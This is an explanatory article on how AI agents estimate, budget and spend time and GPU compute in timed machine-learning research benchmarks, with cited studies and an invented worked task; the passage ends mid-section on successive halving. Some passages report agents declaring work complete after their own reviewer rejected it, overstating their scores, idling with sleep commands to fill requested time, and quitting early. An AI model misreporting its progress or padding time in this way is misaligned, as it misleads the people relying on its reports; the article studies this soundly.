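# How AI agents manage compute and time in machine-learning research: budgeting, stopping and changing course

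## The budgets and decisions in a timed research task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a web search. Researchers now test such agents on machine-learning research. The agent receives a model to train or a program to improve, a score to raise and a deadline, and it works without human help until it submits or the time runs out. Training a model takes minutes to hours, so the agent has time for only a limited number of experiments. Its result depends partly on how well it writes code and partly on which experiments it launches, which it ends early and when it stops. The theory behind these choices is older than language-model agents, and much of it comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best settings of a system when each test takes a lot of time or other resources.

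### How a timed task works

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 timed tasks, each with the same five parts. A written instruction states the goal. A sandboxed environment holds a codebase with a baseline, a working version with plenty of room for improvement. A verifier computes the final score, and a human-written reference solution, which the agent never sees, sets the scale of that score. On tasks whose metric has natural bounds, matching the baseline scores 0 and matching the reference scores 1. The fifth part is a time limit of 2 to 12 hours.

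Other benchmarks give the agent different resources. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) allows 40 to 120 minutes on a single GPU and supplies a training script that the agent may rewrite and an evaluation script that it may not change. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides a repository from a published paper with the paper's own method removed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides no starting code.

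The agent proposes a change, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. A scaffold, the software around the language model, passes the model the instructions and the history so far, executes the commands the model writes and returns the output. The scaffold may also provide a clock, a memory file or a reminder of the time left.

An attempt is one whole try at a task, from first instruction to final submission. A run is a single training job or experiment within an attempt. (Papers use these terms inconsistently. Kampa and colleagues, for example, report five "runs" per agent and task, but each is a whole attempt.) Every run has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights of the network and the order of the training examples. The same code with a different seed gives a slightly different score.

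The agent usually sees a validation score, computed on data it can test against as often as it likes, but is judged on a test score from data it never sees. In *AutoLab*, the agent may run a local evaluation script at any time but has no access to the final test inputs. This separation guards against both cheating and luck. If an agent tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score probably reflects some luck as well as real improvement.

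### Three budgets

Wall-clock time is the time from the first instruction to the deadline, whether or not anything is running. GPU-hours measure processor use. One GPU running for eight hours uses eight GPU-hours, as do four GPUs running for two hours. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. Providers bill for them, so a token budget is often a sum of money.

An agent uses up clock time, GPU-hours and tokens at different rates. In machine-learning tasks, tool execution, mostly training, takes most of the time, as *Timely Machine* (2026) notes in setting up its tests of whether models can use a time limit. Waiting for a long training run uses clock time and GPU-hours but almost no tokens, while rereading a long log or rewriting a data loader uses tokens and clock time and leaves the GPU idle.

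An agent can run out of one budget with plenty of the others left. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of GPU credits. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake and finished with more than half their money unspent, although they could check all three budgets at any moment and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. The models ran in different scaffolds, and the one around GPT-5.6 Sol restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget to spare, so the models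 alone may not explain the difference in spending.

A time limit also needs to specify which activities it covers. In *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of short tasks on tabular data, the limit of 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds covers reading the task, training, iterating and writing the submission file, but not the scoring that follows. An agent that overruns by more than a small grace period gets a timeout even if its submission file already exists. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes an agent that misread the scope of its 12-hour budget for post-training, the further training of an already trained model. It treated the 12 hours as a deadline for all use of the GPU, so it saved its trained model and skipped the final evaluation, which the budget was not meant to cover.

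A time limit can affect an agent's results well before time runs out. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave one agent several different time limits, with prompts that differed only in the limit stated and in the automatic reminders of time left. After the same elapsed time, the agent's results varied considerably depending on its limit. The paper interprets this as a sign that the agent adjusts how much it explores to the time available. If so, the first four hours of a twelve-hour attempt are a poor substitute for a four-hour attempt. The results at each point were based on the best submission the agent had produced so far, picked with hindsight, which may not be the one it would have chosen to hand in.

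### An invented example task

Real tasks differ too much in their numbers to support a single argument throughout, so the following task is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity in the invented task | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | one GPU, one run at a time |
| Wall-clock limit | 480 minutes |
| Full training run | 90 minutes |
| Pilot run (a short run to learn whether a full one is worth its cost) | 10 minutes |
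| Final evaluation, inside the limit | 30 minutes |
| Score | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.01 |

The final evaluation leaves 450 minutes for everything else. Five full runs would use all of them, leaving no time to read the code, do pilot runs or recover from a crash. Four full runs leave 90 minutes. With one GPU, the task can use at most eight GPU-hours, and it uses fewer if nothing is training while the agent thinks or edits. In this invented task, tokens are plentiful, and using minutes within the limit carries no penalty unless an example sets one.

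### Free budgets and priced budgets

Whether an agent should use its whole budget depends on whether the task penalizes use within the limit. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) distinguishes two settings. In the budget-constrained setting, the searcher can use resources up to a limit B without penalty. In the cost-per-sample setting, there need not be a limit, but every test carries a penalty, so the searcher must repeatedly decide whether to run another test or stop with a result it already has.

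Write V for the quality of the result finally submitted, and C for the total cost of all runs in the attempt. The two aims are then:

- free budget: make the expected value of V as large as possible, subject to C ≤ B;
- priced budget: make the expected value of V − λC as large as possible, where λ is the price of one unit of cost, expressed in points of score.

The paper also distinguishes a limit that only has to hold on average from one that the searcher may never exceed. A deadline is the second kind, because an agent cannot make up for overrunning today by finishing early tomorrow.

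Suppose 120 minutes remain in the invented task, just enough for one more full run and the final evaluation. The agent expects the run to raise the submitted score by 0.002 on average, counting the likely case of no gain. If the remaining time is free, the agent should launch the run, provided a safe copy of its best model already exists. Suppose instead that the GPU costs $3 an hour and the sponsor values each 0.01 of score at $10 (both prices are invented). The 90-minute run then costs $4.50 for an expected benefit of $2, so the agent should stop. It would break even at an expected gain of 0.0045. The right decision depends on these prices, which the agent cannot learn from its training curves.

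As the penalty for each sample falls towards zero, the two settings converge. *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination* (2016) observes that the best policy should then take more and more samples, and it uses the problem with a per-sample penalty to put an upper bound on what any fixed-budget policy can achieve. It adds that fixed budgets are so common partly because people often find it easier to set a number of tests than to say what each test is worth.

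Even "free" minutes have value to the agent when it could use them for other work. Early in the invented task, a 90-minute run takes the place of nine pilot runs, so the agent should count what it would have learned from those pilots against the full run. This stops being necessary only near the end, when nothing else useful would fit into the time.

Benchmarks often don't fully specify how an agent's use of resources counts, which makes early stopping hard to judge. Kampa and colleagues found that six of their seven agents typically used all their time, while the seventh, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, used 50.15% of it on average. They think the most plausible explanation is that the agent was saving tokens, though this is a guess. Token use doesn't affect the benchmark score. If the agent was saving tokens, it may have stopped at a sensible point for a customer paying for them, but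 too early for the benchmark.

### The decisions in order

An agent makes six kinds of decision during an attempt, listed below roughly in the order they first arise. It returns to most of them after every run. The numbers are from the invented task.

1. **Estimate.** How long will a full run really take, once loading the data and a possible crash are included? If 90 minutes turn out to be 120, the plan for four full runs needs all 480 minutes and leaves none for the final evaluation.
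2. **Divide.** How much of the 450 minutes should go to pilots, how much to full runs, and over how many different ideas?
3. **Watch.** Thirty minutes into a full run, its validation score lies below that of the previous run at the same point. Ending it saves an hour, but some runs start slowly and finish well.
4. **Judge whether another run is worthwhile.** Two versions differ by 0.005, half the standard deviation between seeds. Would a repeat change which of them the agent submits?
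5. **Change course.** Three runs of one method have failed to beat the baseline. The agent can adjust the method again or pivot, that is, abandon it and start on a different one.
6. **Stop.** The agent has a valid model and time remains. Can that time still be expected to improve the result by more than it costs?

A mistake in one decision can look like a mistake in another. An agent that submits too late may have chosen the wrong time to stop, or it may have made a bad estimate six hours earlier that left it with no good option.

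### What the final score hides

Most benchmarks rank agents by the score of what they submit. Budget management is only one of several factors in that score, and often not the largest. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) argues that, in automated search generally, the best result reached is only a weak signal of how efficiently the search proceeded, because it depends strongly on how much improvement the task allows and on the capability of the underlying language model.

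In *1GC-7RC*, the GPT-5.5 agent produced the best single attempt on four of the seven tasks while leaving half its time unused. On those four, it trained several small models in parallel and combined them, a technique no other agent used in this form. What it would have done with the remaining time is unknown. Qwen 3.6+, an Alibaba model, typically used its whole allowance and launched more training scripts than any other agent, including 36 in one attempt on a molecule-classification task. All 36 used the same basic architecture, and the agent had the lowest average improvement over the baselines across the tasks. Judging time management by the share of time used would therefore rank these two agents in the opposite order to their results, while looking only at results would miss GPT-5.5's unused time.

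Weak code can also make an attempt fail even when the agent used its time well. In three attempts at the language-modelling task of *1GC-7RC*, Claude agents trained a working model but saved it in a form that the locked evaluator could not load. Those attempts have no score, although saving the model correctly would have taken seconds.

An agent can score zero by stopping too early or by running out of time, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these errors. Xu and colleagues inspected 302 attempts that scored zero and found a lack of time awareness. Some agents gave up after very little exploration, and others used the entire budget without producing a valid final solution. Making agents explore longer would address the first problem but worsen the second.

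An agent can leave most of its budget unspent for reasons other than poor budgeting. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn their own abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run. One agent misread the task, wrongly concluding that its workload held 49 items rather than millions. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The study also tried to isolate the effect of the budget by letting agents continue past the limit. Some improved substantially, but in general a shortfall remained. This is fairly direct evidence that poor budget tracking substantially worsens some agents' results but explains only part of their weak performance.

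Luck also affects the result. Suppose that in the invented task a careful planner finds a method whose true score is 0.01 higher than a careless rival's, and each submits one trained model. Seed variation alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 0.014 (0.01 times the square root of 2). If this noise is normally distributed, the planner loses about 24% of such comparisons. Averaging five attempts by each side cuts that to about 6%. More attempts would reduce it further, but they would not correct for a difference in coding skill, which favours the same side every time.

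## Estimating how long the work will take

To plan its runs, an agent needs to know roughly how long each one will take. This estimate determines how many runs fit before the deadline and when it is too late to start another. The agent needs it at the start of the attempt, before it has run anything on the machine.

Overestimates and underestimates cause different problems. If an agent in the invented task expects a full run to take three hours when it takes 90 minutes, it will plan two runs when four would fit comfortably. If it expects 45 minutes instead, it may still be training at the deadline, with nothing to submit unless it saved an earlier model.

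An agent needs to estimate how long its own reading, reasoning and coding will take, and how long the programs it launches will run, especially training. The evidence so far suggests that models usually overestimate the time their own work takes, and that some greatly underestimate how long programs run.

### Why models misjudge their own speed

Processing tokens gives a language model no measure of how many seconds have passed. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a timestamp in the prompt can give a model the current time, but the model has no access to its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a provider's interface and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

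A model's training text contains a lot about how long work takes people, which is a poor guide to how fast an agent works. Kirgis and colleagues think this kind of miscalibration explains why their agents left so much of their six-day budgets unused. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but theirs did not seem to account for this. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again.

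In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had models judge the duration of dialogues and concluded that they can partly convert token counts into elapsed time, though how well they did so varied with model size and reasoning ability. Even a model that does this well would need to know how fast it generates tokens, and its token count would give it no information about a training job that produces no tokens.

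### Estimates for tasks lasting seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, including summaries, stories, logic puzzles and programs ranging from hello-world to a regex engine. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take, then did it while a timer ran. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for the older GPT-4o. The median estimates from two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

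GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the tasks taking longer with more reasoning, which brought the real times closer to the estimates.

An agent could still plan fairly well if it knew which of two jobs would take longer. On randomly chosen pairs of tasks, the models were almost always right, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi also assembled 26 pairs designed to defeat simple rules of thumb, and accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled as harder was supposed to finish sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Some of those pairs were nearly tied, such as one with durations of 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, and most research plans don't need such fine distinctions. But one pair differed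 by a factor of four, which suggests that an agent can misjudge even a large difference when the quicker job looks harder.

Results were more mixed on six longer tasks, in which the models used tools to build or repair small programs. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its attempts ran for about ten minutes, and it underestimated three of these. An agent that usually overestimates how long its work will take can therefore still overrun its forecast when it gets stuck.

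### Estimates for whole agent tasks

Agents in research benchmarks work for far longer than this and can usually consult a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models under those conditions on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering science questions, software engineering, office work and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' time limits. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

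Each agent forecast in one session how many minutes a task would take, and did the task in a separate session with no time limit or requested duration. The upper rows of the table below compare the forecasts with the actual times. The last two rows come from a different experiment, in which the prompt told the agent how long to work. A "typical miss" of 3 means that the agent was off by a factor of three, in either direction, on (geometric) average.

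| Result in *AgentTime* | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical miss of a forecast | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Attempts ending within 5% of a requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
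| Typical miss of a requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Correcting forecasts by a fixed factor would help Sol most. Its forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real durations but were about three times too long, so dividing them by three could reduce its typical miss to as little as a factor of 1.3. Fable's errors were split far more evenly between overestimates and underestimates. Dividing its forecasts by their average bias of 1.3 could not bring its typical miss below a factor of 2, because most of its error varies from task to task.

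Earlier models' forecasts depended much less on the task. In a preliminary study on ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about 90 minutes for most tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, with 64% of them within a factor of 1.5 of the real time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts came that close. On the tasks Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did.

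Forecasts from Claude Opus 5 and Sol did not consistently improve when the models were given the program's documentation, and then a sandbox with tools as well. Sol's forecasts became longer.

In another preliminary study, the agent with Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself. With Sol, the ratio was about three. Both models' forecasts therefore allowed for working faster than people, but on most tasks they were still too long.

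After finishing, the agents could usually work out how long they had taken because their transcripts were full of timestamps and tool durations. Sol's estimates of its elapsed time were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Much of this error came from short science questions. Without those questions, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. A scaffold that trims old output to save tokens should therefore keep the timestamps.

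### Working for as long as instructed

An agent that forecasts poorly may still keep to a schedule set by someone else. For each task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for three different durations in separate attempts. The longest duration was usually 16 times the shortest, and the requests across all tasks ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The researchers told the agents to work for the full period and do the task as well as possible, but nothing forced an agent to keep working until the time was up.

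Fable's working time depended mostly on the task. It usually ran over the shortest requested times, and it stopped early on 89% of the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. When the requested time grew by a factor of 16, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. Fable responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, which is closer to machine-learning research. On one programming-contest problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

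Most of this difference remained when Fable ran in Codex and Astra ran in Claude Code, so it comes mainly from the models. Part of Fable's problem was that it started counting only when it first checked the clock. In one attempt with a 75-second request, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking the time, paced itself from that point and answered after 15 minutes.

Astra did not always use the time well when it finished on schedule. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 agentic attempts that it finished on schedule. In 11 of them, its result was still changing near the end or a necessary job was still running. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran sleep commands. For all three agents, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher on about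 a quarter.

An agent that stops early also relies on its own estimate of how good its result is. In the preliminary ProgramBench study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores by 20 percentage points on average. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, by more than 10 points.

These results apply only loosely to an eight-hour training task. Half of the unrestricted attempts lasted less than about 15 minutes, each agent tried each task once per requested duration, and only four tasks had requested durations longer than 8.3 hours. Training jobs were a small part of the suite, so most of the forecasts concerned the agent's own work.

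### How long programs will run

Models can also make the opposite error and underestimate how long a program will run. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected measured runtimes for training and inference jobs and asked models to predict them from each job's configuration. On 16 text-generation jobs, two open-weight models that saw no example measurements underestimated the runtime by 90% to 99% on average. The error for training jobs may be quite different, but this result is a reason not to divide every estimate by three to correct for agents overestimating their own work. *BAGEN* (2026) also found that frontier models were consistently too optimistic about how much more budget they needed.

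Agents can also misjudge how long a job has been running by mistaking CPU time for wall-clock time. CPU time adds up the time each processor core spends working, so a job that keeps 16 cores busy for ten minutes accumulates 160 minutes of it. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents made this mistake in four instances, killing training after claiming that a script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

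### Timing a small run and extrapolating

The agent can avoid most of these errors by measuring. It starts the real training code on the real machine, lets it run for a few minutes and reads the speed from the log. The time for a full run is then roughly

T = s + cN + vE

where s is the start-up time, c the time per training step, N the number of steps, v the time for one validation pass and E the number of passes.

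Suppose a full run in the invented task has 11,000 steps. After ten minutes, the log shows two minutes of loading data and 1,000 steps in the other eight. The full run should take 2 + 11 × 8 = 90 minutes, ignoring validation. If the agent multiplied the whole ten minutes by 11, it would get 110 minutes, because it would count the loading time 11 times.

A short run can also miss slow operations that happen only later. If the code validates every 5,000 steps and each pass takes four minutes, the first ten minutes contain no validation, and the full run will take 98 minutes. The agent can account for this by timing one validation pass separately. The first few steps are also often unusually slow because the software is still compiling code or filling caches, so the agent should leave them out of the average.

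Records of earlier jobs help too. Garikaparthi recommends that designers log how long each type of task really takes and give the agent a running clock, instead of relying on its estimates. Telling GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task seemed to reduce its average overestimate from 13.2 times to 2.3. However, the tasks before and after were different, and individual estimates were still off by two to four times. In *Think Fast* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received up to 50 measured examples from the same field and estimated how long people take to solve problems to within a factor of about 1.7 on average. Human times are probably easier to estimate, because models' training data contains so much about them.

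Next, the agent sets aside time for work that must happen at the end, such as the final evaluation and saving the model, and for runs that take longer than predicted. It then allocates the rest.

### A real plan and what it missed

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* reproduces a budget that an agent wrote for training a model to turn questions into database queries. The agent had a limit of 43,199 GPU-seconds, just under 12 GPU-hours. It planned a pilot of eight training updates, then one main training run, and set aside time to save the model and generate the final answers.

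| Item | Planned GPU-seconds | GPU-seconds charged |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | at most 900, later 2,700 | 284 |
| Main training | from what remained | 7,152 |
| Final generation | at least 3,000 reserved | 8,590 |
| Saving and clean-up | 1,800 reserved | included above |
| Total | limit of 43,199 | 16,026 |

The plan had the right parts, but its first version capped the pilot at 900 GPU-seconds while requiring 1,800 GPU-seconds to be free for saving. Both requirements couldn't be met, so the cap had to rise to 2,700.

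The pilot also shows why start-up time matters. The main run stopped after 500 updates under a rule the agent had set in advance. If the pilot completed its eight updates, scaling up its full 284 GPU-seconds would predict about 17,700 GPU-seconds for 500 updates, around two and a half times the GPU time charged for the main run. If both runs had the same start-up time and speed, start-up took about 170 of the pilot's GPU-seconds.

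Final generation used nearly three times the compute reserved for it. The agent had budgeted for one GPU, but the system allocated three to every job and counted all of them against the budget. The generation job ran for about 2,860 seconds, so the reserve of 3,000 GPU-seconds would have been just enough if a single GPU had done the work at the same speed. The overrun did no harm because the agent had used so little of its budget. If it had trained until only its reserves remained, it would not have had enough left for the final generation. An agent should therefore run a pilot to check both how long a job takes and how the system counts its GPU use.

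A second attempt used a plan from a separate planning agent. The plan allowed up to 30,000 GPU-seconds for training, but the training run used 8,158. Both attempts ended with about 63% of the limit unused, which in the first attempt was enough for three more training runs of the same length. The first agent could have worked this out early from the pilot, but it had planned only one training experiment.

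Time reserved for a later step also has to fit within the limit that the system enforces. In the attempt that skipped its final evaluation, the plan had given that evaluation a separate budget, but the software running the GPU jobs applied one deadline to everything. When the agent reached the evaluation, it had 1,184 seconds left and estimated it needed about 3,000.

### The budget for the invented task

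The invented task allows 480 minutes. The final evaluation takes 30, and a 20% overrun on one 90-minute full run would take another 18. Setting both aside leaves 432 minutes. The agent first reproduces the baseline, which takes 90 minutes and leaves 342. This gives it a valid model to submit if everything else fails, and it can take the timing measurement during the first ten minutes of the run without using extra time.

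The 20% is a judgement, and an agent with records of similar jobs should use the variation in those records instead. Slack for a single run is enough only if the agent updates its plan after each run, so that when one finishes late it can drop a later one to make up the time. The slack is for an overrun in the last run, when there are no later runs to drop.

Suppose the baseline takes 108 minutes instead of 90. The overrun uses up the 18 minutes of slack, and the agent still has 342 minutes before the final evaluation. It should now expect later full runs to take 108 minutes too. Three of them would take 324 minutes and leave 18, but if one ran 20% over, it would need almost 22 extra minutes. The agent should therefore plan two more full runs instead of the three that the original estimate allowed, and use the remaining time for shorter runs.

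## Dividing the budget among attempts, ideas and scales of run

After reproducing the baseline, the agent in the invented task has 342 minutes to divide. It can try one idea or many, in pilots or in full runs. Whoever sets up the task must similarly choose beforehand between one agent working for the whole eight hours and several shorter attempts, of which only the best result counts.

### One long attempt or several short ones

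Making several attempts helps because results vary. If one attempt reaches a target with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would therefore succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four attempts is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of sixteen is about 1.8 above.

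*RE-Bench* (2024; ICML 2025), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared AI agents with human experts in seven research-engineering environments. The human data came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The comparison used best-of-k scores, which take the best result from k attempts. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

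The 32-hour human result, however, is the best of four eight-hour attempts rather than one continuous attempt. An agent can fill the same total with four eight-hour attempts or sixteen two-hour ones. The 32-hour comparison therefore reflects both how much an attempt improves with more time and how much attempts differ from one another. Experts differ in skill and background, which raises the best of four, whereas repeated attempts by one agent come from the same model. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the ratios are now mainly of historical interest.

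*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tested the same choice with much stronger models. It used 29 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle data-science competitions, and scored each agent by the percentage of human entries it beat. In a short attempt, the agent could do test runs that used little compute but only one successful main run, and it submitted one result. Single attempts scored steadily higher as their time limit grew. In sets of attempts totalling six hours, however, raising the limit per attempt beyond about three hours hardly improved the best-of-k result. Attempts with a 12-hour limit ended far earlier on average, so these limits overstate how long the agents worked.

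With 24 hours in total, a single long session did better than independent attempts limited to six hours each, and better than short attempts that passed work from one to the next under three different rules. Every agent in the table ran on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The middle column shows the score of the submission that did best on validation, and the last column shows the score of the one that did best on the hidden test.

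| How the 24 hours were divided | Percentile, chosen on validation | Percentile, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Each attempt continues from the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Each attempt continues from the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Each attempt continues from a good or little-explored one | 66.9 | 70.9 |

The single session beat the independent attempts by 5.1 percentile points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.0). The two methods' best submissions were almost equally good, and the difference came from choosing which submission to use. The independent attempts lost 6.8 points because the submission with the best validation score was often not the best on the test, while the single session lost only 1.9 points this way.

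The researchers suggest that one reason may be that each independent attempt sets aside its own validation data, so scores can't be compared across attempts. In a separate 12-hour comparison, they gave all attempts a common starting solution with a shared validation split. This cut the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0, but it also lowered the best available submission from about the 68th percentile to the 63rd.

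Extra tools may explain part of the single session's lead. The session could check the remaining time and run jobs in the background, but the short independent attempts could not. Without these tools, the session reached 65.3, only about one point above the independent attempts. Removing only the background-job tools did no harm, so being able to check the time probably mattered more. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, the independent attempts beat the single session by 4.0 percentile points, although the session won more medals.

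Running three sessions at once on the same machine did not clearly help. On 14 tasks, it raised the best available submission from the 69.3 percentile to 71.8, but the submission chosen by validation score gained about one point and won slightly fewer medals. Letting the three sessions send each other messages lowered the chosen submission's percentile to 58.9. Agents also have to manage parallel work, and some parallel runs in *ResearchGym* failed.

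Splitting the budget into shorter attempts also means repeating the baseline and final evaluation in each one. In the invented task, a four-hour attempt needs 90 minutes for the baseline, 30 for the final evaluation and 18 for slack. That leaves 102 minutes, enough for one full run of a new idea. Two such attempts would therefore test two ideas, while one eight-hour attempt has time for three. In a two-hour attempt, the baseline and final evaluation would take all 120 minutes.

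Independent attempts are most useful when an agent sometimes gets stuck early and does not recover. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in systems that repeatedly improve their own solutions. Among searches with identical settings, some settle at a low score and never leave it. The paper's method keeps several searches going and decides after each round which one to continue, using a bandit rule, a method for dividing trials between options with unknown payoffs. Most of the budget can then go to the search that is doing best, without the system having to choose one at the start.

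### Few ideas or many

Within an attempt, the agent must decide how many ideas to try. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) compared broad and narrow exploration on eight research problems, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each agent had three runs per problem, and in each run it started from a published codebase with a working baseline and had 100 steps to improve it.

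The agents searched in different ways. The AI Scientist develops many ideas in parallel. AIDE builds a tree of solutions and returns to earlier ones to start new branches. Claude Code mostly refined a single line of work. To measure diversity, the researchers used a model that analyses program structure to turn each version of the code into a vector, then averaged the vectors' distances from their centre.

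| Agent and model | Problems on which it came first | Diversity | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20.7 | 100% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-5 | 2 (one tied) | 25.0 | 100% |
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 1 | 20.3 | 38% |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 18.5 | 79% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 1 (tied) | 12.0 | 7% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that exploring diverse ideas could be more productive than focusing on one direction. Diversity correlated positively with performance on six of the eight problems and negatively on the other two. However, the last column of the table suggests another explanation, which is that the broad explorer ran far more experiments. Claude Code usually chose to stop after about seven of its 100 steps, and failures in a cloud service cut some AIDE attempts short.

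The scoring also favoured agents that completed more steps. The researchers used the test set itself to pick each agent's best result from the three attempts, so more tries gave an agent more chances of a lucky score. Claude Code ran on a different model from the other agents, and AIDE could edit only one file, which hampered it in codebases with many files. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of breadth.

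In a second *FML-bench* paper, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by running six agents on 18 problems with the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent had 100 steps, and only the version with the best validation score went to a final test. The number of distinct families of solution an agent tried was no longer significantly associated with its result, and neither was its token use or working time.

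Autoresearch, a very simple strategy that keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, did nearly as well as the best strategy. It improved on the baselines by an average of 0.192, on a scale normalised for each problem, compared with 0.193 for the second version of the AI Scientist, which searches a tree in four stages. Both moved far from the original code in a few consistent directions. OpenEvolve, which maintains a varied population of solutions, produced the largest number of distinct solutions per valid step but stayed closest to the baseline, and it ranked in the middle.

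The researchers propose that the right breadth depends on how common improvements are. If many small changes help, an agent gains by taking the first improvement and building on it. If most changes fail, an agent that does this can get stuck, and it does better with several starting points. As a first test, they built an agent that begins with the simple strategy and spreads out when progress stalls, and it outperformed the other six. This result gives only tentative support to their explanation because most of the evidence is correlational.

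The agents could also run more experiments than many timed tasks allow. A hundred steps can take a few days, and the step count doesn't include time spent thinking. In the invented task, 342 minutes would be enough for 34 pilots or three full runs, so the agent can explore many ideas only if it tests most of them briefly.

### Pilot runs and full runs

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed successive halving for choosing a training configuration, a set of choices such as the learning rate. It treats the decision as a tournament:

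1. Start with n candidates and a total budget B.
2. Split B equally between about log₂ n rounds.
3. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates and train them.
4. Rank the candidates by validation score, drop the worse half and go to the next round.

The number of candidates halves each round, so the training time per candidate doubles. Most candidates receive little training, while the strongest receive much more.

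Suppose the agent in the invented task has eight ideas and 240 minutes for comparing them. There are three rounds of 80 minutes.

| Round | Ideas | Minutes per idea | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| All rounds | | | 240 |

Eight full runs would take 720 minutes, more than the task allows. After the 240 minutes, the agent can train the winner in a 90-minute full run, which leaves 12 of its 342 minutes.

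This assumes that each run starts from the beginning. In the original method, candidates continue from where they stopped. With two minutes of loading at the start of every session, the winner would already have done 64 of its 88 minutes of training. Finishing it would take 26 minutes instead of 90, leaving 76 minutes. But many training recipes lower the learning rate gradually over a planned length. A run that completes this schedule in ten minutes can't simply be extended to 90, and one on a 90-minute schedule may look poor after ten.

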